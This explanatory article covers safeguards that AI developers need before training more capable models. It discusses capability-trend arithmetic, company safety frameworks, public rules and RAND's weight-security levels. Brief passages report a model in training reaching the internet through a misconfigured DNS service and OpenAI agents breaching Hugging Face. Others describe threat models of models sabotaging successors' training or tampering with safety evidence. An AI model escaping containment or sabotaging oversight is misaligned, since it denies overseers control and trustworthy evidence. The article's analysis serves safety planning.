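# Safeguards Needed Before Training More Capable AI Models, and Why Some Take Years

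## What are long-lead safety prerequisites?

Long-lead safety prerequisites are safeguards that an AI developer needs before it trains a more capable model, and that take many months or years to put in place. The two usual examples are security strong enough to keep someone from stealing the model, and tests good enough to show whether the model could help cause a catastrophe. A developer that wants them ready for a particular training run has to start well in advance, often before anyone knows whether the run will produce a dangerous model.

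Frontier training means training a model meant to match or exceed the most capable existing models. It includes the reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success) that follows the first training phase. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out catastrophic harm itself or seriously help someone attempting it, for instance by coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. Several developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches specified levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

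### Where the idea comes from

The name "responsible scaling policy" was also the general term in 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and then went by the name ARC Evals, set out what such a policy should contain. As METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines it, an RSP specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which releasing models or building stronger ones would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR wanted five components:

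- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue;
- protections, the measures that contain the risk below those limits;
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response, what the developer does once a model passes a limit;
- accountability, the means by which outsiders can check all this.

Lead time matters for the response component, which METR framed as a question for the developer: if a model passes a limit and the protections can't be improved quickly, is the company prepared to pause? The question would hardly matter if every safeguard took a week, because the pause would last only a week. METR expected some safeguards to take far longer. It wrote that adequate protection for an AI that could automate AI research might require major advances in basic science, which could take a long and hard-to-predict time, and that a policy might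 commit its developer to pause indefinitely until those advances arrived.

In October 2023, Paul Christiano, a researcher who had earlier led OpenAI's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend), applied this point to governments. He argued that a government that shared his view of the risk should already have policies that would often lead to temporary pauses in practice. It might require developers to add protective measures before training models larger than any that existed, and some of those measures, such as major improvements in risk evaluations and information security, "may take a fairly long time". He gave no number of months, but he said that he expected security against a motivated state to be extremely difficult, and that an affirmative case for the safety of much stronger models would take novel science.

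That same month, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that sufficient protection would need information security that "could take years to build up", along with breakthroughs in alignment science on which nobody could put a timetable. He wrote that even decades might or might not be enough. He also saw a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years, and thought it unrealistic to have the protections in time if that happened. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through the marriage, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

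These statements are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They are judgements by well-placed people, without a project schedule behind them, and they are not independent. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content of its proposal and thanked Karnofsky for help with the framing. The statements have gained some support since. In November 2026 Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking as a private citizen, said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that security at the leading labs "is not strong enough" and that their risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough either. Those are close to the two gaps he had named three years earlier, and they are part of his case for slowing down now in his lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). But the gaps may have stayed open because the work is slow or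 because developers put too little into it, and we can't tell which from his remarks alone.

### The arithmetic

A safeguard's lead time is the time between deciding to build it and having it work. If a model will cross a capability threshold in T months and the matching safeguard has a lead time of L months, work on the safeguard must start within T − L months. If the threshold is 18 months away and the safeguard takes 12 months, the developer can wait at most six months to start. If the safeguard takes 24 months, work should have started six months ago. Unless the developer finds a way to shorten the work, it can either delay the training run by six months or go ahead without the safeguard.

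Both numbers are uncertain, and T also depends on how fast models improve. The most common measure of that improvement is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, roughly 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

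METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. A model that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than a human would. It also explains that success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

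In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 paper for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At the current rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/3.6) over a project of L months. To show how sensitive this growth is to the doubling rate, the last column below assumes that each doubling takes twice as long.

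| Lead time | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in task length | Growth if a doubling took 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | about 3-fold | about 2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3 | about 10-fold | about 3-fold |
| 18 months | 5.0 | about 32-fold | about 6-fold |
| 24 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold | about 10-fold |

By the time a developer finishes a six-month safeguard started today, models will handle tasks roughly three times as long as they do now. For a 24-month safeguard, the tasks will be roughly a hundred times as long.

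Suppose a safeguard must be in place by the time models can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the safeguard has a 24-month lead time, work on it would have to start when models can manage tasks of a little over an hour and a half, not far above what the best models could do in March 2025. Few people would see a model like that as an emergency. On the same trend, models would go from 27 hours to 160 hours in about nine months, so a developer that began the 24-month project now would finish about 15 months late.

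All of this extrapolates a trend, and small errors compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring, but an error of 10% would still turn the hundredfold growth over 24 months into anything from about 67-fold to about 170-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, since one plausible systematic error shifts them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would change the date at which models cross a threshold fixed in hours of real work by about four months.

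The horizon also measures the length of tasks rather than danger. Being able to complete software tasks a hundred times longer does not make a model a hundred times more useful to someone building a biological weapon, and METR's task set contains little that bears on biology. Even within AI research, the horizon overstates what models can do, because the test tasks are tidy and self-contained. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of real internal research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October 2026, which would put a 50% horizon on that work nearer to three hours than to 27. The agents are still improving at this work, though. They managed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks by October, so the length of task they could handle at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months.

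The pace of progress is not steady either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found acceleration on three of four capability measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is less clear whether other abilities have sped up as much. Acceleration shortens T but does not by itself shorten L. Suppose a threshold is 24 months away at the current pace and the safeguard takes 18 months, which leaves six months of slack. If the pace then doubles, the threshold is only 12 months away, and the safeguard will be six months late even though the developer's plans haven't changed.

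Anthropic may be in roughly this position. It has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development by then. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. At the bottom of that range the company still has some time, but at the top it has already passed the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.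 Several critics in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained about the redactions.

### Where the delay comes from

Some of the delay is engineering and construction. This is true of much security work, where specialists already know in outline what to build. How long it takes depends on which attackers the developer wants to keep out. The research organisation RAND grades protection from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A project manager can estimate L for such work, and an estimate that is off by a third still gives a useful start date.

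No such estimate exists for unsolved research. Karnofsky declined to put a timetable on alignment breakthroughs, which in effect means that L has no known upper bound, so T − L gives no start date. A developer can start the research immediately and hope it succeeds in time. It can also make the training run conditional on the result, which is what METR's indefinite pause amounts to.

Better evaluations involve both kinds of work, and METR's tests show how long that work can take. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that even its updated task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and said it was prioritising the measurement of stronger models. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Results on harder tasks came out in November, nearly ten months after the January report. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would have grown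 more than sixfold in that time. METR is a small organisation with other work to do, so a better-funded effort might have been quicker, but METR was extending an existing method. For a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, researchers would first have to develop a method.

Waiting for evidence also adds time before L begins. If a developer starts work only in month E, when the evidence persuades it, the safeguard arrives in month E + L. If it waits for a test to show that its model has crossed the threshold, E equals T and the safeguard arrives L months late. Karnofsky (2025) made the same point about policy in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, arguing that waiting until the risks are well characterised could mean waiting until catastrophic risk is already too high.

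Long-lead safeguards complicate the case for responsible scaling policies. METR argued that people who think the worry about dangerous capabilities is premature could still accept these policies, because development stops only if tests find such capabilities. That argument works when safeguards are quick to build. But a developer has to spend money on a long-lead safeguard well before any test finds a dangerous capability, and a sceptic can fairly object to paying for protection against one that may never appear. METR partly anticipated this, since it wanted the policies to show developers which protections to plan ahead for.

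One option is to start work at a warning level far enough below the threshold to leave L months before models reach it. At the pace of the time-horizon trend, though, a safeguard that takes 24 months needs a warning level about a hundred times lower than the threshold. METR cautioned in 2023 that the science of these evaluations was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building measures that reliably catch early signs without constant false alarms. Building such measures becomes harder as the warning level is lowered.

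## Which safeguards would be needed before training, not only before release?

A safeguard has to work by the time the danger it guards against begins. Some dangers begin when the public gets access to a model, but others begin during training. For those, T in the arithmetic above is the date when a model with the dangerous ability first exists on the developer's computers. A developer that plans around the launch date instead will overestimate how much time it has.

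### Why release is too late for some safeguards

A training run saves copies of the weights as it goes. Anyone who steals a late copy has a working model even if the developer never releases it, and the developer can't repair that copy, watch how people use it or take it back. Product filters don't help, because they are separate programs that a thief can leave out. So security has to be good enough before the run produces weights worth stealing.

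How much theft adds to the danger depends on the threat. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in May 2025 that its security standard at the time did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The biological threat it was considering came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a general trick for getting around a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model inside the company. This reasoning holds if a thief keeps the model private, but a thief who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model that could not be fixed later.

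Models also act before release, when filters on the public product can't yet protect against what they do. In reinforcement learning they often run code and use software tools, and a capable model can use those tools in ways nobody intended. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, an OpenAI research model still in training got limited internet access on September 20, 2026, through a misconfigured DNS service (the system that looks up web addresses). OpenAI had already tightened its network isolation because its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. After training, employees start using the model for their own work, where it may have access to the internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure.

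Finally, a model can become more dangerous after its developer has tested it, because further training, better prompting and new tools improve its abilities. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy therefore called for new tests after six months of such improvements, even if the company hadn't trained a larger model. OpenAI similarly reconsiders its EU safety reports at least every six months and revises them if further training changes a model's abilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But a developer can't retest a stolen model, so it needs security strong enough for what the model could become in someone else's hands, for as long as the weights stay useful.

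Safeguards need to be in place before a training run reaches a dangerous level of capability, which may be well after the run starts. A run starts with a model that can do nothing, so a developer could begin without the safeguards, test the model during training and stop if it nears the threshold. This avoids delaying runs that turn out harmless, but it works only if the tests catch the dangerous ability in time and the company is willing to leave an expensive model unfinished. If the missing safeguard takes a long time to build, the model might stay unfinished for a year or two. A developer that wants to avoid that has to forecast what the run will produce before starting it.

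### What can wait

Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which its page of policy updates still lists (Anthropic, 2026), separate deployment safeguards from security safeguards. The deployment plans had four layers: access rules for different kinds of customer, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring that looks for misuse afterward, and a procedure for patching jailbreaks. All four sit between the model and its outside users, so a developer doesn't need them until it has outside users. It can build and test them on an earlier model while the new one trains.

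Even so, a safeguard that can wait for release may need an early start. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished on October 6, nearly three months ahead of its target, but the work had taken more than seven months and covered only one part of one release-stage safeguard.

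Filters also offer less protection inside the company. Anthropic's policy notes that employees may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. If a model is dangerous without its filters, anyone who can use it unfiltered could pose a risk from the first day of internal use.

### The candidate prerequisites

Six kinds of safeguard may be needed before or during training. Nearly all of them have a quick part and a slow part, and the last column is a rough judgement of which part dominates.

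| Safeguard | Question it answers | Mainly slow or quick? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations and forecasts | What will the model be able to do, and when? | Slow. Running an existing test is quick, but inventing a better one is not. |
| Weight security | Could someone steal the model? | Slow against states, quicker against ordinary criminals. |
| Containment and monitoring during training | Could the model reach systems it shouldn't, and would anyone notice in time? | Quick. |
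| Evidence of alignment | Would the model try to cause harm if it had the chance? | Slow, with no known end date. |
| Internal access controls | Could an employee misuse or secretly alter the model? | Quick. |
| Outside review | Do people without a stake in the answer agree with the developer? | Quick, if the developer grants access. |

Containment and monitoring count as quick safeguards because engineers already know how to isolate computers and log what happens on them. OpenAI wrote stricter isolation rules and began applying them within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But on August 18, a significant number of its workloads for Astra, an unreleased model, were still waiting to move to the new environment. Quick work can also leave gaps, and the model that got out through the DNS service did so a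 month later.

Evidence of alignment is slow to gather for a different reason. Before a run starts, there is no model to examine, so the developer can only reason from earlier models, smaller runs and the training method. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does some of this even for existing models. Part of its case that they have no severe hidden misalignment is that earlier Anthropic models seemed to have none. The report also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is what a developer would most like to rule out before a larger run.

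Access controls are mostly permission settings, which a company can change quickly. Anthropic's 2024 plans included removing standing access to the weights, requiring more than one person to approve access, and granting it only temporarily. Controls that would also stop the people who run the company are harder to design. Anthropic now recommends them for the most capable models.

Outside review requires little technology, but it depends on the developer's willingness. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. The quickest realistic timetable from promise to finished assessment is therefore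 about six months. METR's work concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so at least some of the review bears on training itself.

The four organisations have less access than OpenAI promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say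 so.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has a table of four capability thresholds. For each one, the table lists Anthropic's own plan and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic calls the protections it already applies "ASL-3". They include classifiers, vetted access for trusted users, jailbreak testing and security controls.

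| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known types of chemical or biological weapon.** A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them. | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, whether through the product or through stolen weights. |
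| **New types of chemical or biological weapon.** A model can stand in for the scarce experts whom such a project would otherwise need. | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. | The same argument, but covering well-funded and well-staffed attackers. This probably takes security of roughly SL4. |
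| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** A model has enough access and ability that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports. | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. |
| **Automated research.** A model can replace large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed them up. | Complete ambitious security research projects. Log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems. Assess alignment systematically. Beat the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks. Publish the results, with outside review. | Strong arguments that users, thieves and insiders, including those backed by leading states, won't get significant help towards catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves.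 This probably takes security of roughly SL4. |

For known weapons, Anthropic's plans nearly match its recommendation. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. The security it recommends is also modest, aimed at preventing opportunistic theft.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans first differ at the threshold for new weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could help a team with, say, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably then need SL4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied more widely, but doesn't name SL4.

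Anthropic again expects to meet its recommendation on misalignment. A model too weak to commit serious sabotage unnoticed needs little further defence, so the argument that it is safe can be simple at first. The argument gets harder as models become able to do this, and the developer then needs monitoring, limits on what each AI system can access, and evidence that its models don't tend to deceive. This threshold is the most closely connected to training, because Anthropic's main near-term worry is that models used widely inside an AI company could manipulate how their successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

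The two columns differ most on automated research. Anthropic would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI plausibly caused the doubled pace of progress mentioned earlier. The policy illustrates the doubled pace with effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold at the doubled pace. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily meet the threshold.

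For that level, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security that can withstand well-resourced attackers. Its own plan is to complete research projects on how to achieve this. It had launched those projects by April 2026, but it could complete them and learn only that the ideas don't work. The other items in its plan are more concrete, and it has finished the one on jailbreaks. But none of them amounts to the strong argument in the right-hand column, and Anthropic says that it cannot on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

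Version 3.0 of the policy introduced the two columns. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that if the industry column describes what it takes to keep the world safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. He reads the policy as a plan of action that binds Anthropic to very little. Anthropic responds that one company's restraint can't fix the risk from all of them, which can be true even if thezvi is right. The company column is the relevant one for judging which safeguards will be in place before the next training run.

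Some of these thresholds are no longer hypothetical. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, says the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This evidence is thin and second-hand, but it is reason enough not to assume that Anthropic is still short of the research threshold, as it believed it was in August.

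Does any of this make training conditional? The 2024 version did. It kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic has since dropped. The current policy commits the company to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models past the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
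- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The first commitment can apply before the model exists, so it is a real condition on training. But it doesn't cover the case where a close competitor has weaker protections. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. With several companies near the frontier, that case looks like the most likely one.

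The policy also requires Anthropic to report on models the public never sees. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, by which time employees may have been using the model for weeks. In practice, the company does more than the policy requires. Its August report covers sandboxing and monitoring during training, weight security, and a review before internal deployment.

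### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, must also have sufficient safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in well-secured systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

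OpenAI's rule about training takes effect only when a model reaches the Critical level, which is too late to start on a safeguard that takes a long time to build. OpenAI reduced this problem in August 2026 by acting before it had classified its Astra model as Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it paused any Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, which included stronger protection and encryption of the weights.

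OpenAI has since applied more of its requirements during training. By August 18 it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It also required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and said it would extend the Preparedness Framework to match.

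In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of written, evidence-backed argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls a safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

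By November, OpenAI had arranged its safeguards around three stages, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): research, use by employees, and release. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models with no live internet access. Later, as the model gains wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

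These rules cover the conditions for training in much more detail than Anthropic's policy does, but they mostly concern quick safeguards such as isolation and monitoring, which OpenAI added in the middle of a project. The published rules don't require a run to wait until the weights are safe from a major state, or until someone has invented a better test for a danger that current tests measure badly.

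Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses more on release than on training. In the September 2025 version, the company said it reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. It was extending these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, but internal deployment still comes after training. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the company tests its Gemini models with automated evaluations and specialist red teams (people who try to break the safeguards). Such tests can also find problems during training, but training depends on the results only if the developer has said in advance which result would stop a run.

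### What public rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a condition on training. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must evaluate their models for severe risks, protect the weights and the computers that hold them throughout each model's life, and state which attackers this security is meant to stop. They also agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

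Since that promise covers development, a signatory that found the risk of a half-trained model unacceptable would have to fix the problem before continuing training. But the developer sets the criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't set a security level that must be in place before a training run of a given size can start.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic abilities, secures the weights of unreleased models, and handles risks from using its models internally. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The law doesn't require a minimum level of security, either before training or at any later stage. But if a developer promised in its framework to hold back a training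 run, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise.

That gives companies a reason to be careful about what they put in the document. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's requirements in compliance frameworks separate from the policy described above. OpenAI (2026) has likewise written a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The risk processes in the governance framework apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI's broader promises about training are in other documents. Separating the documents this way could leave the most demanding promises with the least legal force, even if the only purpose is to keep the drafting tidy.

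Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. During both training and deployment, the companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members are to check this work. Each company must find its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

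In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. By December 31, 2026, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will put the controls into effect. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. They therefore have less than two months to write the standards. That is enough time to write down existing practice or add some monitoring, but far too little to build a safeguard with a long lead time. The accord does not stop a company from training while it works on such a safeguard.

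None of the three sets of rules requires a particular safeguard to be ready before a frontier training run begins, though a future law might. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators based inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI. These limits would apply directly to development, whether or not the company planned to release the model.

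## How strong would security against model theft have to be?

Public rules leave developers to decide how well to protect their weights. The protection they need depends on who might try to steal the weights, since a company that can keep out criminals may barely slow down a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) therefore grades security by the attackers it can stop, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Anthropic and others still use this scale to say how secure a model should be.

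### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorted possible attackers into five categories by the people, time, money and access they could bring to one operation, then defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker can bring | Main idea of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
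| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard security products and cloud services |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Best practice everywhere, with no blind spots |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Very few ways to touch the weights, and two independent layers of protection |
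| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state powers such as intercepting communications | Critical protections built into hardware, and four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, and methods years ahead of public knowledge | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, and eight layers |

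The budget in the SL4 row is ten times the one above it, and the budget in the SL5 row is a hundred times the SL4 budget. A model worth less than $1 billion can still attract an attack of the SL5 kind, because states build tools and access over decades and use them on many targets. One more operation therefore costs them much less than the total.

Reaching a level doesn't make theft impossible. RAND describes SL4 as likely to stop most standard operations by leading states, and SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If defences stop 95% of attempts, a thief who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through. To reduce that to about 10%, the defences would have to stop 99%.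 The formula is only a rough guide because both sides learn from a failure, so real attempts aren't independent.

### The ways in

RAND counted 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that would bring a thief closer to the weights, and put them into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines;
- taking over existing credentials, such as an employee's password;
- undermining the system that controls access;
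- getting around that system altogether;
- methods specific to AI, such as imitating a model by training on its answers;
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping;
- physical access to the equipment;
- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, which includes bribing staff, blackmailing them or planting a new recruit.

RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods in the real world. Its experts scored how feasible each method would be for each category of attacker against an average technology company with SL1 security. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A developer that has planned only for criminals may not have considered those eight.

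The scores for states are the least certain. The experts largely agreed about amateurs, criminals and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about what states can do and about attacks that use suppliers, physical access or human spies. Published cases can't settle the disagreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, a defence designed around known cases will be too weak, but outsiders can't check this.

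### Why weights are hard to protect

Nobody could use a model whose only copy was on a disk in a vault. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, use by the company's own staff, serving the public over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. Each setting adds machines that hold the weights and people who look after those machines.

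RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless that number is cut to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the conflict, because most people who work with a model need only to run it, and a narrow, closely monitored interface can allow that without letting them read out the weights.

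The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and a company can restrict how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take about 23 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. But the machines also have to send out the model's answers, and a busy public service needs to send far more than that. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others said they were both ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

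A thief needs only one copy of a model, and running it costs almost nothing compared with training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND had already counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

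An attacker also needs only one weak point. Even excellent protection against hacking does not stop a bribed engineer, and a thief can steal a forgotten copy of the model from a less secure machine, however well the other machines are protected. The higher levels therefore cover staff vetting, suppliers and buildings as well as software.

Security is somewhat easier before release, because a model in training has no customers and doesn't have to be reachable from the internet. RAND's SL5 design therefore keeps weights on an isolated network except when they are in production use. RAND thought that running a public service at SL5 would need further research and development.

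### Stealing the recipe instead of the model

A state with its own data centres might prefer to steal the knowledge of how to train a frontier model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to this knowledge, which includes the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power to get the same result, a gap that stealing the newer methods could close at once.

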